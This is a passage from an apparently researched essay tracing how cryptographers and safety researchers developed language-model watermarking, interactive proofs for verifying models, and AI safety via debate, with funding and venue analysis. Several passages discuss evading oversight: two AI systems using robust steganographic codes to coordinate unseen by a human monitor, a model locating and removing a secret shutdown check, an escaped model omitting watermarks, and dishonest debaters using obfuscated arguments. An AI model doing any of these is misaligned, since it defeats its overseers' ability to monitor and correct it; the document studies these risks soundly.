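where δ is the average entropy per token and α is the acceptable chance of error. Halving the entropy quadruples the length required, but cutting the error rate from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles it. With the prototype, which the OpenAI engineer Jan Hendrik Kirchner built, a few hundred tokens seemed to be enough.

### From a blog to the cryptographers

In the November lecture, Aaronson gave the rule only for equally likely tokens. He explained the general version to Filan the following spring and said he was writing a paper. Cryptographers were still citing the lecture transcript on his blog in 2024, so the usual reference for the first scheme is a talk he gave to a student club. On its research blog, Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, dates the scheme to the summer of 2022 and calls it the first cryptographic AI watermark it knows of.

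In 2023 Aaronson also spoke on watermarking at a workshop on language models at the Simons Institute, a centre for theoretical computer science in Berkeley. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2023) cites this talk. Aaronson also gave an invited plenary talk, "Neurocryptography", at Crypto 2023, one of the main cryptography conferences. The title was his own word for the study of hiding things in machine learning models and finding them again. He had told Filan that backdoors alone would make up a large part of cryptography's future.

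On 26 May 2023, before the Crypto talk, the cryptographers Miranda Christ of Columbia, Sam Gunn of Berkeley and Or Zamir, then at Princeton, submitted *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* to their field's preprint server. They defined the problem formally and pointed out a gap in Aaronson's guarantee.

The gap comes from the short strings that determine r. The same string always produces the same numbers, so repeating a prompt produces the same answer, whereas an unmarked model's answers would vary. Aaronson knew this and suggested mixing in some true randomness, which weakens the mark. Christ and colleagues say his guarantee holds only while nobody sees two outputs that share a long enough run of text. A tester who chooses the prompts can easily obtain two such outputs.

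### What undetectability adds

Their definition applies computational indistinguishability to watermarking. A tester can query the original model and a second system, which is either the same model or a watermarked copy. The tester may send any prompts to both, choosing each one based on earlier answers. The watermark is undetectable if every efficient tester has only a negligible advantage in telling whether the second system is watermarked.

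This also means that watermarking cannot make text worse in any way that an efficient test could measure, because the test would expose the watermark. The paper also requires soundness, meaning that text written independently of the key has a negligible chance of triggering the detector. Teachers had already accused innocent students because of unreliable classifiers.

To meet the definition, the software needs fresh numbers for every response, and the detector must be able to recover them from the text alone. The software therefore uses the opening of each response as a seed. It draws the first tokens at random according to the model's own probabilities and tracks how improbable the text so far is. A passage that the model would produce with probability 1 in 1,024 has 10 bits of what the paper calls empirical entropy, because 1,024 is 2^10. Once the opening reaches, say, 128 bits, the software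 feeds it into the pseudorandom function along with the key and uses the results to choose the remaining tokens. The chance that another response has the same opening is at most 2^−128, so in practice the numbers never repeat. The text does not mark where the opening ends, so the detector tries every possible end point and looks for one that gives the rest of the text an unusually high score.

Any undetectable scheme needs entropy in the model's responses. If a prompt has only a few likely answers, a tester can ask it many times and measure how often each answer appears, and a watermark on those answers would have to change the frequencies. Christ and colleagues prove that a tester can expose any sound scheme that marks responses with at most t bits of entropy, using a number of queries that grows exponentially with t. They also show that high average entropy is not enough, using the example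 of a model that nearly always stops at once but occasionally writes a very long random string. Its average entropy can be arbitrarily high, but almost none of its responses can carry a watermark.

### Codes that look like noise

The 2023 detector needs an unbroken run of the model's text. A user can defeat it by asking for an emoji after every word and then deleting the emojis. *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes* (Christ and Gunn, CRYPTO 2024) introduced a new cryptographic object to handle random edits.

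An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that it survives damage. The simplest one repeats every bit three times. Redundancy creates a pattern, but an undetectable watermark cannot have a visible one. The codewords of a pseudorandom code therefore look like random bits to anyone without the key, while the key holder can recognise them even after damage. Christ and Gunn say it was not obvious that such codes should exist.

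In their construction, the key hides a list of parity checks, each of which tests whether a few particular bits add up to an even number. A random string passes about half of the checks. A codeword would pass all of them if the encoder did not deliberately flip some of its bits. In a toy version with three bits per check and 10% of bits flipped, a codeword passes about 76%, and over many checks the difference from 50% is unmistakable. To anyone without the list, the codeword looks random as long as certain problems are hard, chiefly Learning Parity with Noise, the problem of solving a system of equations over bits when some of the answers are wrong.

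The watermark replaces the model's random bits with a codeword. Suppose the text is a string of bits, and the model gives the next bit a 0.3 probability of being 1. If the codeword has a 1 in that position, the software writes a 1 with probability 0.6. If the codeword has a 0, the software writes a 0. Codeword bits look like fair coin flips, so the overall probability of a 1 is still 0.3. When the model gives 0 and 1 equal probability, the text copies the codeword exactly. The finished text is therefore a copy of the codeword with some errors, and the detector only has to check whether the codeword is still recognisable.

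Editing the text damages the mark further. If enough text remains, the mark survives random substitutions at any fixed rate below one half and, when the text is varied enough, random deletions at any fixed rate below 100%. Translation or thorough paraphrasing can still remove it. Christ and colleagues also prove that anyone who can make the model continue a given opening can remove any undetectable watermark by requesting one token at a time. At 2023 prices, this would have raised the cost of an 8,000-token text from $0.48 to about $960.

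Pseudorandom codes soon became a subject of their own. *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) shows that anyone who can build a robust undetectable watermark can also build such a code, so the question Aaronson raised at OpenAI is formally a question about codes. In *New Constructions of Pseudorandom Codes*, Ghentiyala and Guruswami (2025) investigate which hardness assumptions are enough to build them, and mention watermarking as an application. The codes also appear in *Attribute-based Undetectable Watermarking for Generative AI Models* (2026).

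### What drew the younger authors in

The 2023 paper's acknowledgements name only funders, not Aaronson or anyone at OpenAI. The paper motivates watermarking with a problem familiar to academics: a student uses a language model to do her homework for "Machine Learning 101". The authors then reveal that a model wrote this opening paragraph. The slides for their talk give more reasons to care, none of which is alignment: misinformation, mass online campaigns, plagiarism, pressure from the US government, and "model collapse", the loss of quality when models train on other models' output.

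Gunn had already worked with Aaronson. In 2019, when both were at the University of Texas at Austin, they wrote *On the Classical Hardness of Spoofing Linear Cross-Entropy Benchmarking*, a short paper about Google's claim to have built a quantum computer that could outperform any ordinary one. Google had supported the claim with a statistical score computed from the machine's outputs, and Aaronson and Gunn asked how hard it would be for an ordinary computer to fake a good score. Watermark detection similarly uses a score to judge what produced a sample. Zamir had co-written the 2022 backdoor paper, which the watermarking paper cites as another use of cryptographic indistinguishability in machine learning.

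The link to Aaronson probably helped bring the problem to Gunn's attention, but there is no sign that Aaronson assigned it to him. The 2023 paper describes the OpenAI scheme as a project "he mentions in his blog" and says what its guarantee "appears" to be, whereas people working closely with Aaronson would have known what the guarantee was.

Watermarking also interested cryptographers because of its connection to steganography. Steganography has had formal definitions since 2002, and applying its standard definition of security to language models gives something very close to undetectability. Pseudorandom codes also solved an old problem in steganography by giving the first provably secure method in which the hidden message survives errors and the sender and receiver do not have to keep a synchronised record of past messages. This was a natural problem in the sense used here, and Christ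 and Gunn present the solution as one of their main results.

Researchers also took up some of Aaronson's other questions. He told Filan that he did not know how to make a watermark that anyone could check but only the company could insert. *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2023) presented one that anyone can check, and Christ and Gunn combined public checking with protection against forgery. Aaronson also asked whether a watermark could sit inside the weights of a model that anyone can download. Christ, Gunn and others worked on this in *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (2024), while Christ was a student researcher at Google.

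Watermarking only partly fits the idea that useful results came from outside the safety community. A safety team's recruit posed the problem and found the trick that leaves the text unchanged. University cryptographers then supplied the definitions, the main impossibility proofs and the codes, for reasons that had little to do with alignment. Their work counts as outside by employer, venue and stated motive. The first paper eventually appeared at COLT 2024, a learning theory conference, and the second at CRYPTO. But the work began partly inside the safety community, which the four markers don't show because they describe each paper separately.

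Aaronson's job at OpenAI probably brought the theory forward by months rather than making it possible. In January 2023, John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published a watermark for language models that visibly shifts the model's choice of words. Aaronson said that others had independently rediscovered some of his ideas and that people were always going to come up with them.

### Deployment

OpenAI never deployed the scheme. In April 2023 it was still weighing the pros and cons, and that July it was among several companies that pledged to watermark AI content. By December 2025 Aaronson was reporting that the company had decided against his method, partly because it feared that customers would dislike watermarking and move to a competitor. Better theorems do not solve this commercial problem, because even a watermark that nobody can notice makes a product less attractive to people who want to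 hide that they used it, and a company that adopts one alone is the only one that risks losing them.

Google has gone further. According to Aaronson, Google DeepMind uses a method extremely similar to his in its Gemini models, as part of a system called SynthID. But people have to apply to use the text detector, and he says Google grants access sparingly, so it is little help to the teachers who keep asking him for a way to catch cheating. This is Aaronson's account alone, and he has an interest in the matter, but he was well placed to know about the OpenAI decision.

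### Is watermarking alignment?

Besides the general question of whether anyone can stamp an AI, Aaronson has another answer for alignment colleagues who worry little about cheating students. When Filan asked him in 2023 how catching cheats would connect to matters of "cosmic concern", he replied that if researchers cannot control the small misuses of present models, they have little hope with a superhuman one. He compared this to P versus NP, the most famous open problem in complexity theory. People have solved many problems that must be solved on any route to the answer, but they don't know how much remains. He added that if no path leads from present models to dangerous ones, there may be less to worry about.

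Filan objected that the frightening systems may be different in kind, because they could foresee the safeguards and deceive their builders. Aaronson expects deception to develop gradually, with clumsy attempts that people can study long before skilful ones appear. He conceded that if the change came abruptly, the situation would sound hopeless to him too.

The reply works better as a defence of studying present models than as a defence of watermarking. The software that samples the tokens adds the watermark, so text is marked only if whoever runs the model wants it to be. A thief with a copy of the weights could leave the watermark out, and so could a model that had escaped its owner's control. Preventing this would require building the watermark into the model itself, which Aaronson told Filan he did not know how to do. The scheme does help a company limit misuse of its own service, which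 is a real safety benefit, though his colleagues were asking about a different one.

The later theory may matter more to AI safety researchers. If two AI systems shared a key, they could also use a method for hiding messages that survive editing to coordinate without a human monitor noticing. Christ and Gunn do not discuss this, and their example is the traditional one of a prisoner hiding messages in letters that a warden reads. Filan suggested a more benign use, in which the watermark would serve as a hidden off switch. A model would shut down whenever it read a text with a high secret score, which only the key holder could write. Aaronson worried that the model might find the part of itself that computes the score and remove it.

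## Why did two communities apply interactive proofs to AI separately?

Watermarking passed from an AI company to universities, but cryptographers and safety researchers each applied interactive proofs to AI independently, starting from the same complexity theory. Much of the split comes from their choice of verifier. The cryptographers wanted a computer program to check a model or its answers, while the safety researchers wanted a person to do the checking, and the most famous theorem about interactive proofs fails when the verifier relies on human judgement.

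### What a weak verifier can check

Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs in 1985, and László Babai published a similar idea the same year. In a 1992 paper Adi Shamir proved that IP = PSPACE, which shows how much a weak verifier can learn from a powerful prover it does not trust. IP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a polynomial-time verifier can settle by questioning a prover. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is deciding who wins from a given position in Hex on a large board.

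The main trick is to turn logic into arithmetic. Write 1 for true and 0 for false, so that "x and y" becomes xy and "x or y" becomes x + y − xy. Suppose the prover claims that three of the four ways of setting x and y make "x or y" true. The verifier could try all four, but with 100 variables there would be 2^100. Instead it asks the prover to add up the cases for y and give the total as a polynomial in x. The honest answer is

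(x + 0 − 0) + (x + 1 − x) = x + 1.

The verifier checks that the values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 3. It then picks a random number for x, say 5, and asks the prover to justify the value there, which is 6.

A prover who falsely claims a total of 4 has to send a different polynomial, such as 2x + 1. This agrees with x + 1 only at x = 0, so at x = 5 the prover has to defend another false value, 11. Each round removes one variable, and at the end the verifier evaluates the formula itself at the random numbers it chose. One hundred variables therefore take about 100 rounds. (Shamir's full theorem needs extra steps to keep the polynomials small.)

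The verifier must be able to evaluate the formula at x = 5, even though 5 is neither true nor false. This is easy with a formula, but someone who can judge whether a contract clause is fair cannot say how they would judge it if the truth value of some fact were 5.

### From rented computers to trained models

Shamir's prover has unlimited computing power, which no real computer has. Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum therefore studied provers that run in polynomial time, in a paper subtitled "Interactive proofs for muggles" (journal version 2015). They had in mind a client who pays an untrusted server to run a long computation and wants to check the result in much less time. Theorists call such proofs doubly efficient. Related methods, which are secure only against provers with limited computing power, are now widely used in practice, for example in private cryptocurrency payments.

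Training a model is also a computation, so a client could ask for proof that the trainer ran the agreed program. In their February 2026 lecture, Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan point out that such a proof would not show that the model is accurate, robust, fair or aligned. The client cares about the resulting model and would be happy for the trainer to use a better method.

Goldwasser, Rothblum, Jonathan Shafer and Amir Yehudayoff therefore proposed checking the result in "Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning", presented at the theory conference ITCS in 2021. Their stated motive was that people increasingly rely on data analyses and need a way to verify the results, and they did not present this as a safety problem.

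Their notion, PAC verification, starts with a class F of models and an unknown distribution of labelled examples. Write err(h) for the probability that model h mislabels a random example. The verifier and prover each draw examples and exchange messages, and the verifier then either outputs a model or rejects. The accuracy parameter ε and confidence parameter δ appear in two requirements:

- With an honest prover, the verifier outputs, with probability at least 1 − δ, a model h for which err(h) ≤ min over f in F of err(f) + ε.
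- With any other prover, the probability that the verifier outputs a model that breaks this bound is at most δ.

For example, suppose the best model in the class is wrong 20% of the time, ε is 0.05 and δ is 0.01. The verifier may then accept a model that is wrong up to 25% of the time, and has at most a 1% chance of accepting a worse one. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) writes m_V for the number of examples the verifier draws and m_P for the number the prover draws. The aim is to make m_V much smaller than the number of examples needed to learn a model from scratch.

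A verifier can easily check a prover's model if some model in the class makes no mistakes. It tests the prover's model on fresh examples and rejects it at the first mistake. A model with an error rate above 5% passes 90 tests with probability below 0.95^90, which is just under 1%. Ninety examples are therefore enough for any class, whereas learning usually takes more examples when the class is more complicated. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) combines a check on random examples with the "muggles" protocol to verify models as general as polynomial-sized circuits.

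Verification is harder when every model in the class makes mistakes. Tests can show that a model is wrong 25% of the time, but not that every other model in the class is about as bad or worse. The 2021 paper solves this for models that answer "yes" on up to d separate intervals of a line. Learning such a model takes a number of examples proportional to d, but verifying one takes only about √d, ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on ε. If d is 10,000, √d is 100. Roughly, the prover describes how the data lie along the line, and the verifier checks the description against its own examples. This takes far fewer examples than the verifier would need to work out the description by itself, for much the same reason that a group of only 23 people is likely to include two with the same birthday. But the paper also gives a class for which verifying takes almost as many examples as learning.

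### Models that prove their answers

"Models That Prove Their Own Correctness" (2024), by Noga Amit, Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Rothblum, addresses the problem that a model's average accuracy doesn't show whether a particular answer, such as one patient's diagnosis, is right. A self-proving model gives an answer and then proves to a fixed verification program that the answer is correct. The model only has to succeed on most inputs from a given distribution, but the verifier must reject wrong answers with high probability on every input, whatever model it interacts with.

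There are two ways to train a model to prove its answers to a verifier. In transcript learning, the trainer collects conversations in which the verifier accepted a correct answer, and trains the model to imitate them. This requires a supply of proofs. In reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, the model interacts with the verifier directly and receives a reward when the verifier accepts. This method doesn't require existing proofs, but the model has to convince the verifier occasionally at the start or it will have no successes to learn from.

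Amit and her co-authors tested the idea by training a small transformer to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. For 84 and 60 the answer is 12, and a proof is the pair of multipliers −2 and 3, because

−2 × 84 + 3 × 60 = 12.

The equation 3 × 60 − 2 × 84 = 12 helps prove that 12 is the greatest common divisor of 84 and 60. Any number that divides both 84 and 60 must also divide the left-hand side, so it can't be larger than 12. The verifier only has to check that the equation holds and that 12 divides both numbers. The model learned to give correct answers more easily than to prove them, but adding the intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm to the training transcripts closed most of that gap.

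This shows that a network can learn to produce proofs, but in a case where mathematicians have known for centuries what a proof looks like. Nobody has a comparable verifier for diagnoses. Hammond and Adam-Day (2024) note in *Neural Interactive Proofs* that PAC verification and self-proving models both depend on hand-designed verifiers. Their own method trains the verifier as well.

### Two debaters and a human judge

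Safety researchers started from human judgement. People can teach an AI system their goals by judging which behaviour is good, but this fails when a task is too complicated for them to judge directly. Irving and colleagues proposed debate for such tasks, with a person as the judge.

"AI Safety via Debate" (2018) proves that a polynomial-time judge can settle any problem in PSPACE by judging a debate, if both debaters play perfectly. A judge who reads one proposed solution can settle only problems in NP, where a correct solution is easy to check. The proof is short because every PSPACE problem can be written as a two-player game, where the question is whether the first player can always reach a final position that satisfies some simple rule, whatever the second player does. The debaters play the game, so the judge only has to check the final position. The argument still works if checking the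 rule involves asking a person, because it never gives the rule's variables values other than true or false.

"AI safety via debate" also includes a small experiment with images of handwritten digits, in which the judge was a program that saw only a few pixels. Letting two debaters choose the pixels raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. This differs greatly from human debate, since the debaters could only reveal true pixels and could not mislead the judge with words.

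The assumption of perfect play turned out to be a serious problem. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described obfuscated arguments. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. Both debaters can quickly learn from a standard test that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that each range contains no factors. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but would have to factor the number to say which. Barnes and her colleagues saw the same pattern when people debated physics questions.

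### Checking one step of a long argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) requires the honest debater to run in polynomial time. Its motivating case is an AI that drafts laws and contracts, where a misplaced comma can cost millions and no expert has time to read every draft closely. The paper models the expert as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without revealing how it works.

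Complexity theorists had known since the early 1990s that IP = PSPACE is false for computations that use certain oracles. A theorem relativises if it remains true whatever oracle everyone can consult. Brown-Cohen and colleagues get a theorem that does relativise by making two provers compete.

In the simplest version, debater A writes out every step of an argument, debater B points to a step it claims is wrong, and the judge checks that step. B wins if and only if that step is wrong. If the argument has T steps, each debater needs time proportional to about T log T, but the judge needs only a constant number of human judgements, however long the argument is.

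People often disagree, so the main theorem assumes that each question has a fixed probability of receiving the answer "yes". A states that probability at each step. If B objects, the judge polls people to see whether A's figure is about right. The theorem also uses a number K, which measures how sensitive the conclusion is to small errors. If no answer's probability changes by more than 0.01, the probability of the final conclusion must change by less than 0.01K. For questions of length l, the costs are

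- debaters' time: O(K² T log T)
- judge's time: O(K² + l log T)
- human judgements: O(K²).

The judge reaches the right verdict with probability at least 3/5, and repeating the debate can bring that probability as close to 1 as desired. Irving and his co-authors also checked a version of the proof in Lean, a proof-checking language.

In one example, an AI reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. It leaves out one study and estimates that three quarters of people would find a clear flaw in the study's method. If a second AI objects, human raters judge only whether the method has a clear flaw.

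However, a constant number can be very large. With K = 1, the protocol as written requires about 20 million judgements of the disputed step. That figure is probably loose, and the Lean version uses different constants, but nobody could run the protocol in this form.

The theorem also assumes a lot about human judgement. The debaters have to predict people's answers accurately, and those answers count as correct by definition. A patient person must also be able, in principle, to check the whole written argument. This requirement avoids obfuscated arguments, but it excludes the extremely long arguments that made the 2018 proposal attractive.

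### Arguments too long to write out

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2024), in *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, returned to debates that break a question into smaller and smaller parts. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) proposed a way to run them in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each is true, without having to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this until they reach a question a person can answer.

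In the prime number example, Bob can give each of the ten ranges a 90% chance of being empty. Alice does not know where the factors are either, so she will probably pick an empty range, and Bob's estimate will be off by only 10 percentage points. Alice's reward is proportional to Bob's error, so she gains little from obfuscation.

The main theorem requires arguments to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has at most a ρε probability of being wrong whenever each subclaim has at most an ε probability of being wrong. Suppose eight of twelve studies find that a drug works. Overturning any two of the eight would remove the majority. If the two are chosen at random, each of the eight has a one in four chance of being overturned, but the majority is certain to be lost, so ρ is 4. In a proof with ten essential steps, ρ is 10 because one wrong step invalidates the proof.

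Let d be the number of levels of subclaims. If Alice can answer every subclaim and her argument is stable, honesty earns her, on nearly all questions, an average payoff of at least

1/ρ^(d+1),

whatever Bob does. For any strategy of Alice's there is also a Bob who limits her average payoff to

Pr[Alice's answer is correct]/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a small error that Bob can reduce by using more computing power. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, honesty earns at least 1/256, while an Alice who is right half the time gets at most 1/512 plus η. Brown-Cohen and colleagues deduce that if training reaches a suitable equilibrium, Alice answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε, where ε is a small error they can choose in advance.

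The second bound holds even when arguments are unstable, so instability does not help a dishonest Alice. It can make the protocol reject a true claim, but that is safer than accepting a false one. However, with q subclaims at each level, the bound on the size of Bob's circuit contains a factor of 2^(3q), which is about a billion for q = 10. The proof shows only that a good Bob exists. The procedure that constructs him requires the true answers, so nobody can run it, and whether ordinary training would find such a Bob is an empirical question.

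The first version of the theorem was wrong because it defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities. The theorists Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the mistake and became co-authors. Aaronson's alignment grant supported Li, according to the July 2026 revision.

Here too, the human judge is an oracle whose answers count as true. Stability allows for some uncertainty about the subclaims, but not for a judge who is consistently wrong about the final question.

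### What the guarantees cover

| | Claim checked | What a dishonest prover may do | What stays informal |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAC verification | A model is nearly the most accurate in its class | Anything | Whether accuracy on this data is what the client needs |
| Self-proving models | One answer is correct | Anything | Whether the verification program captures correctness |
| Doubly-efficient debate | An argument would survive patient human checking | Anything, with unlimited computing power | Whether the human judgements are right |
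| Prover-estimator debate | A claim follows from subclaims down to a human judgement | Any strategy for which the estimator has somewhat more computing power | Whether the judgements are right and stable arguments exist |

The cryptographers' guarantees work with a single prover and without an honest opponent, but somebody has to supply labelled data or write a verification program. Debate can handle questions that nobody knows how to write as a program, though it needs two well-matched AI systems and an incentive for one to expose the other's mistakes.

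### "This AI will be nice"

Aaronson says debate was the direction that most excited his OpenAI colleagues, but he sees an obvious difficulty in applying theorems like IP = PSPACE to AI. They need a mathematical statement to verify, and he does not know how to formalise "this AI will be nice and will do what I want". He suspects that formalising that goal is about 90% of the problem.

The cryptographers see the same difficulty. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan tell their students that a definition of what it means to do what humans want would have to remain stable under optimisation, meaning an AI trained hard to satisfy the definition should not find a way to meet its wording without doing what humans want.

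Debate researchers reply, in effect, that nobody has to formalise niceness. In their theorems the computation is a set of instructions in ordinary language, such as "check that each step of this plan is safe", and the oracle is a person who understands them, which is why the theorems have to relativise. The debate establishes that the person would approve the plan after checking every step. This is a good reply to the objection as Aaronson put it, because the theorem can be stated precisely without defining "safe".

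But it moves much of the difficulty into the oracle. *Computational Complexity Theory*, a list of research problems from the UK government's AI Security Institute, includes systematic human error as a major problem for debate. The institute's staff note that judges often share the same biases. If five judges are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is wrong less than 1% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the vote is still wrong 10% of the time.

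Approving an answer is also different from trusting the AI that gave it. In UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, training is meant to reward the right behaviour, but this would need good human input, a solution to obfuscated arguments and a guarantee that the AI explores enough possible answers during training, as well as debate. The sketch relies on continued training to keep the AI behaving that way after deployment, and only where single mistakes are not disastrous. So debate researchers have an answer to Aaronson, but it is a narrower claim than "this AI will be nice".

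### Who cites whom

The separation was never complete. The 2023 debate paper credits the "muggles" paper with inspiring its model and takes the term "doubly-efficient" in its title from that line of work. The prover-estimator paper cites Amit and her co-authors, and its central proof uses a variant of outcome indistinguishability, the property that no tester in a given class can distinguish predicted outcomes from real ones. Rothblum and Michael Kim were two of the five theorists who introduced this idea in 2021. Rothblum also worked on delegation, PAC verification and self-proving models, and Kim worked on the backdoor paper.

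Neither debate paper cites the 2021 paper on PAC verification. This gap is understandable because PAC verification compares a model with labelled data, while debate is for questions where nobody has reliable labels. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) draws on earlier debate papers and on complexity theory from as far back as 1977. UK AISI recommends both self-proving models and *Neural Interactive Proofs* to people who want to work on its problems.

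By spring 2026 Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan were teaching the two lines of research together at MIT. Their course description lists both interactive proofs and debate protocols. The schedule has one lecture on PAC verification, two on self-proving models and two on alignment, though none has debate in its title.

Kalai, who co-wrote the "muggles" paper, later worked on the safety researchers' problem. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) cite both lines of work and argue that debate's assumptions may be unrealistic, because the two AI systems must be equally capable and one of them must be truthful. They ask whether a single prover could be enough even when the computation consults human judgement.

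Checking only some of the answers isn't always enough. Annalisa Barbara, Alessandro Chiesa and Ziyi Guan proved in 2025 that some computations with oracles have no efficient proof of this kind. If one wrong answer can change the result, the verifier may have to check them all. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that the result is robust, meaning it stays the same even if a small fraction of the answers are wrong. The prover first commits to all the questions and answers with a cryptographic fingerprint, so it cannot change them later. It then proves that the computation gives the claimed result with those answers, and the verifier asks the human expert a random sample of the questions.

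Suppose the result stays the same even if 5% of the answers are wrong. To change it, a dishonest prover must falsify more than 5% of them, and 40 random checks will miss every false answer less than 13% of the time. With 120 checks, the chance falls to about 0.2%. The number of checks needed does not depend on how many questions the computation involves.

Robustness plays much the same role here as stability does in prover-estimator debate, so redundant evidence is still needed even without a second AI. Chen and colleagues suggest rephrasing questions or asking several people, which helps only if the answers contain different mistakes. They also leave open how to verify a task that nobody knows how to do, because their verifier needs a description of the computation even though it is too weak to carry it out.

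## Who paid for the work, and where was it presented?

Funding and venue are two of the four markers that separate outside results from inside ones. They are easier to check than motives, because many papers list their funders and conferences publish what they accept. The table covers nine hand-picked works: the best-known from each of the three families, plus three watermarking papers that itemise their grants. Six concern watermarking, so conclusions about money apply mainly to that family. A dash means the table compares that paper only by venue and employer.

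| Work | Year | Venue | Authors' employers | Funders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, Irving and colleagues | 2018 | Online preprint | OpenAI | OpenAI, as employer |
| PAC verification, Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff | 2021 | ITCS | UC Berkeley, Weizmann Institute, Technion | — |
| Backdoors, Goldwasser and colleagues | 2022 | FOCS | UC Berkeley, Simons Institute, MIT, Institute for Advanced Study | Unclear; no funding statement in the preprint |
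| First watermark, Aaronson | 2022 | Talks and his blog | OpenAI, on leave from the University of Texas | OpenAI, as employer |
| Undetectable watermarks, Christ, Gunn and Zamir | 2023 | COLT 2024 | Columbia, UC Berkeley, Princeton | — |
| *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* | 2023 | Online preprint | UC Berkeley, Wisconsin, Virginia, NYU Shanghai, Meta | US Air Force, US Army, National Science Foundation (NSF), Bakar Fund, J.P. Morgan, Visa, Supra, Stellar |
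| Whether models can learn to watermark, a Stanford group | 2023 | ICLR 2024 | Stanford | Open Philanthropy, Stanford fellowships, Two Sigma, Tianqiao and Chrissy Chen Institute |
| Pseudorandom codes, Christ and Gunn | 2024 | CRYPTO | Columbia, UC Berkeley | — |
| *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* | 2024 | Online preprint | Columbia, UC Berkeley, Google | NSF, Google, Amazon |

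Two of the three itemised funding lists contain no safety funder. The money came from American science and defence agencies, technology companies, banks and payment firms. Supra and Stellar work on blockchains, which depend on digital signatures. They were presumably supporting cryptographers in general, some of whom then put signatures into machine-written text.

Google was closer to the subject, since it watermarks its own models and has an obvious use for the results. It employed one of the four people who wrote the 2024 paper on open-source models, took on Miranda Christ as a student researcher, paid for Sam Gunn's doctoral fellowship, and gave a grant to Christ and her adviser, Tal Malkin.

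### Who chose the topic?

Much of this funding let researchers choose their own topics, so a reader can infer less from a funder's name than it might seem. Gunn's fellowship and the Stanford and Two Sigma fellowships supported individual doctoral students, while NSF grants pay for projects that researchers propose themselves. *Simons Foundation Launches Three Math Sciences Initiatives* describes an extreme case, in which mathematicians without major public funding were offered $7,000 a year for five years, too little for a funder to direct a research field.

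Other money was meant for a particular subject. Google gave its grant to Christ and Malkin under a programme called CyberNYC, whose name suggests cybersecurity. OpenAI hired Aaronson to think about the foundations of alignment, although he then chose watermarking himself. When safety funders later made grants to attract theorists, they usually named alignment as the subject.

Open-ended funding helps explain how theorists could work on backdoors and watermarks without anyone in the safety community asking them to. A doctoral student with a fellowship can switch to a better problem without having to persuade a funder that it matters. This freedom also makes funding weak evidence of motive, since Gunn might well have written the same papers if a safety funder had paid for his fellowship on the same terms.

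The Stanford paper is the counterexample, because its acknowledgements list an Open Philanthropy award for the project and an Open Philanthropy gift to Tatsunori Hashimoto, one of the researchers. So the safety community's best-known funder was paying for watermarking research by 2023, though the recipients were machine learning researchers and their results came from experiments.

Open Philanthropy's funding also contributed to the theory. It paid for the experiment in which the Stanford group found that a watermark a model has learned disappears when somebody trains the model further on ordinary text. The group left a more durable version as an open problem. *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models*, by Christ, Gunn, Malkin and Mariana Raykova, cites this finding and presents a watermark that an attacker provably cannot remove without damaging the model, under certain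 assumptions about what the attacker knows. Google, Amazon and the NSF funded that theoretical work.

### The Simons Institute

The two communities met most often at the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing at UC Berkeley. The institute's main backer is the Simons Foundation, a New York charity that Marilyn and Jim Simons set up in 1994 to support mathematics and basic science. The foundation chose the theory of computing as the institute's subject, then convened experts to define its scope. It planned to spend $6 million a year for ten years, which matches the $60 million grant reported in eCampus News' *California chosen as home for computing institute* (2012). The institute was supposed to study the mathematical foundations of computer science and apply them to fields such as health care, astrophysics, genetics and economics. The foundation seems to have kept paying after the first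 ten years, since Kindora's *The Simons Foundation Inc* lists $3.75 million in grants to the institute in 2025.

The institute usually runs two semester-long programmes at a time. A small group of organisers brings 60 to 70 researchers to Berkeley for the whole semester, and others come for workshops lasting a few days. Fellowships pay for junior participants. The aim is to put people from different fields in one building for months, with no obligation to produce anything in particular.

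Goldwasser became the institute's director in January 2018, and Michael Kim was based there when the two wrote the backdoor paper with Vaikuntanathan and Zamir. The institute was therefore a workplace for this research more than a year before it held its main events on language models.

The first of those events was the August 2023 workshop where Aaronson spoke on watermarking. Its speakers were a mixed group, according to the programme reproduced on the blog Nuit Blanche. On the Wednesday, Pamela Samuelson, a legal scholar, spoke about copyright and Goldwasser chaired a panel. That afternoon, Nicholas Carlini of Google DeepMind asked whether aligned models stay aligned under attack. Paul Christiano then spoke on formalising explanations of neural network behaviour, the central problem of his Alignment Research Center.

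The institute then held a special year on language models, in two parts. The first part opened in September 2024 with a "boot camp", a series of introductory lectures for people from other fields. In one of these lectures, *On large language models and transformers*, Ganguli (2024) approached the subject from physics, neuroscience and theory.

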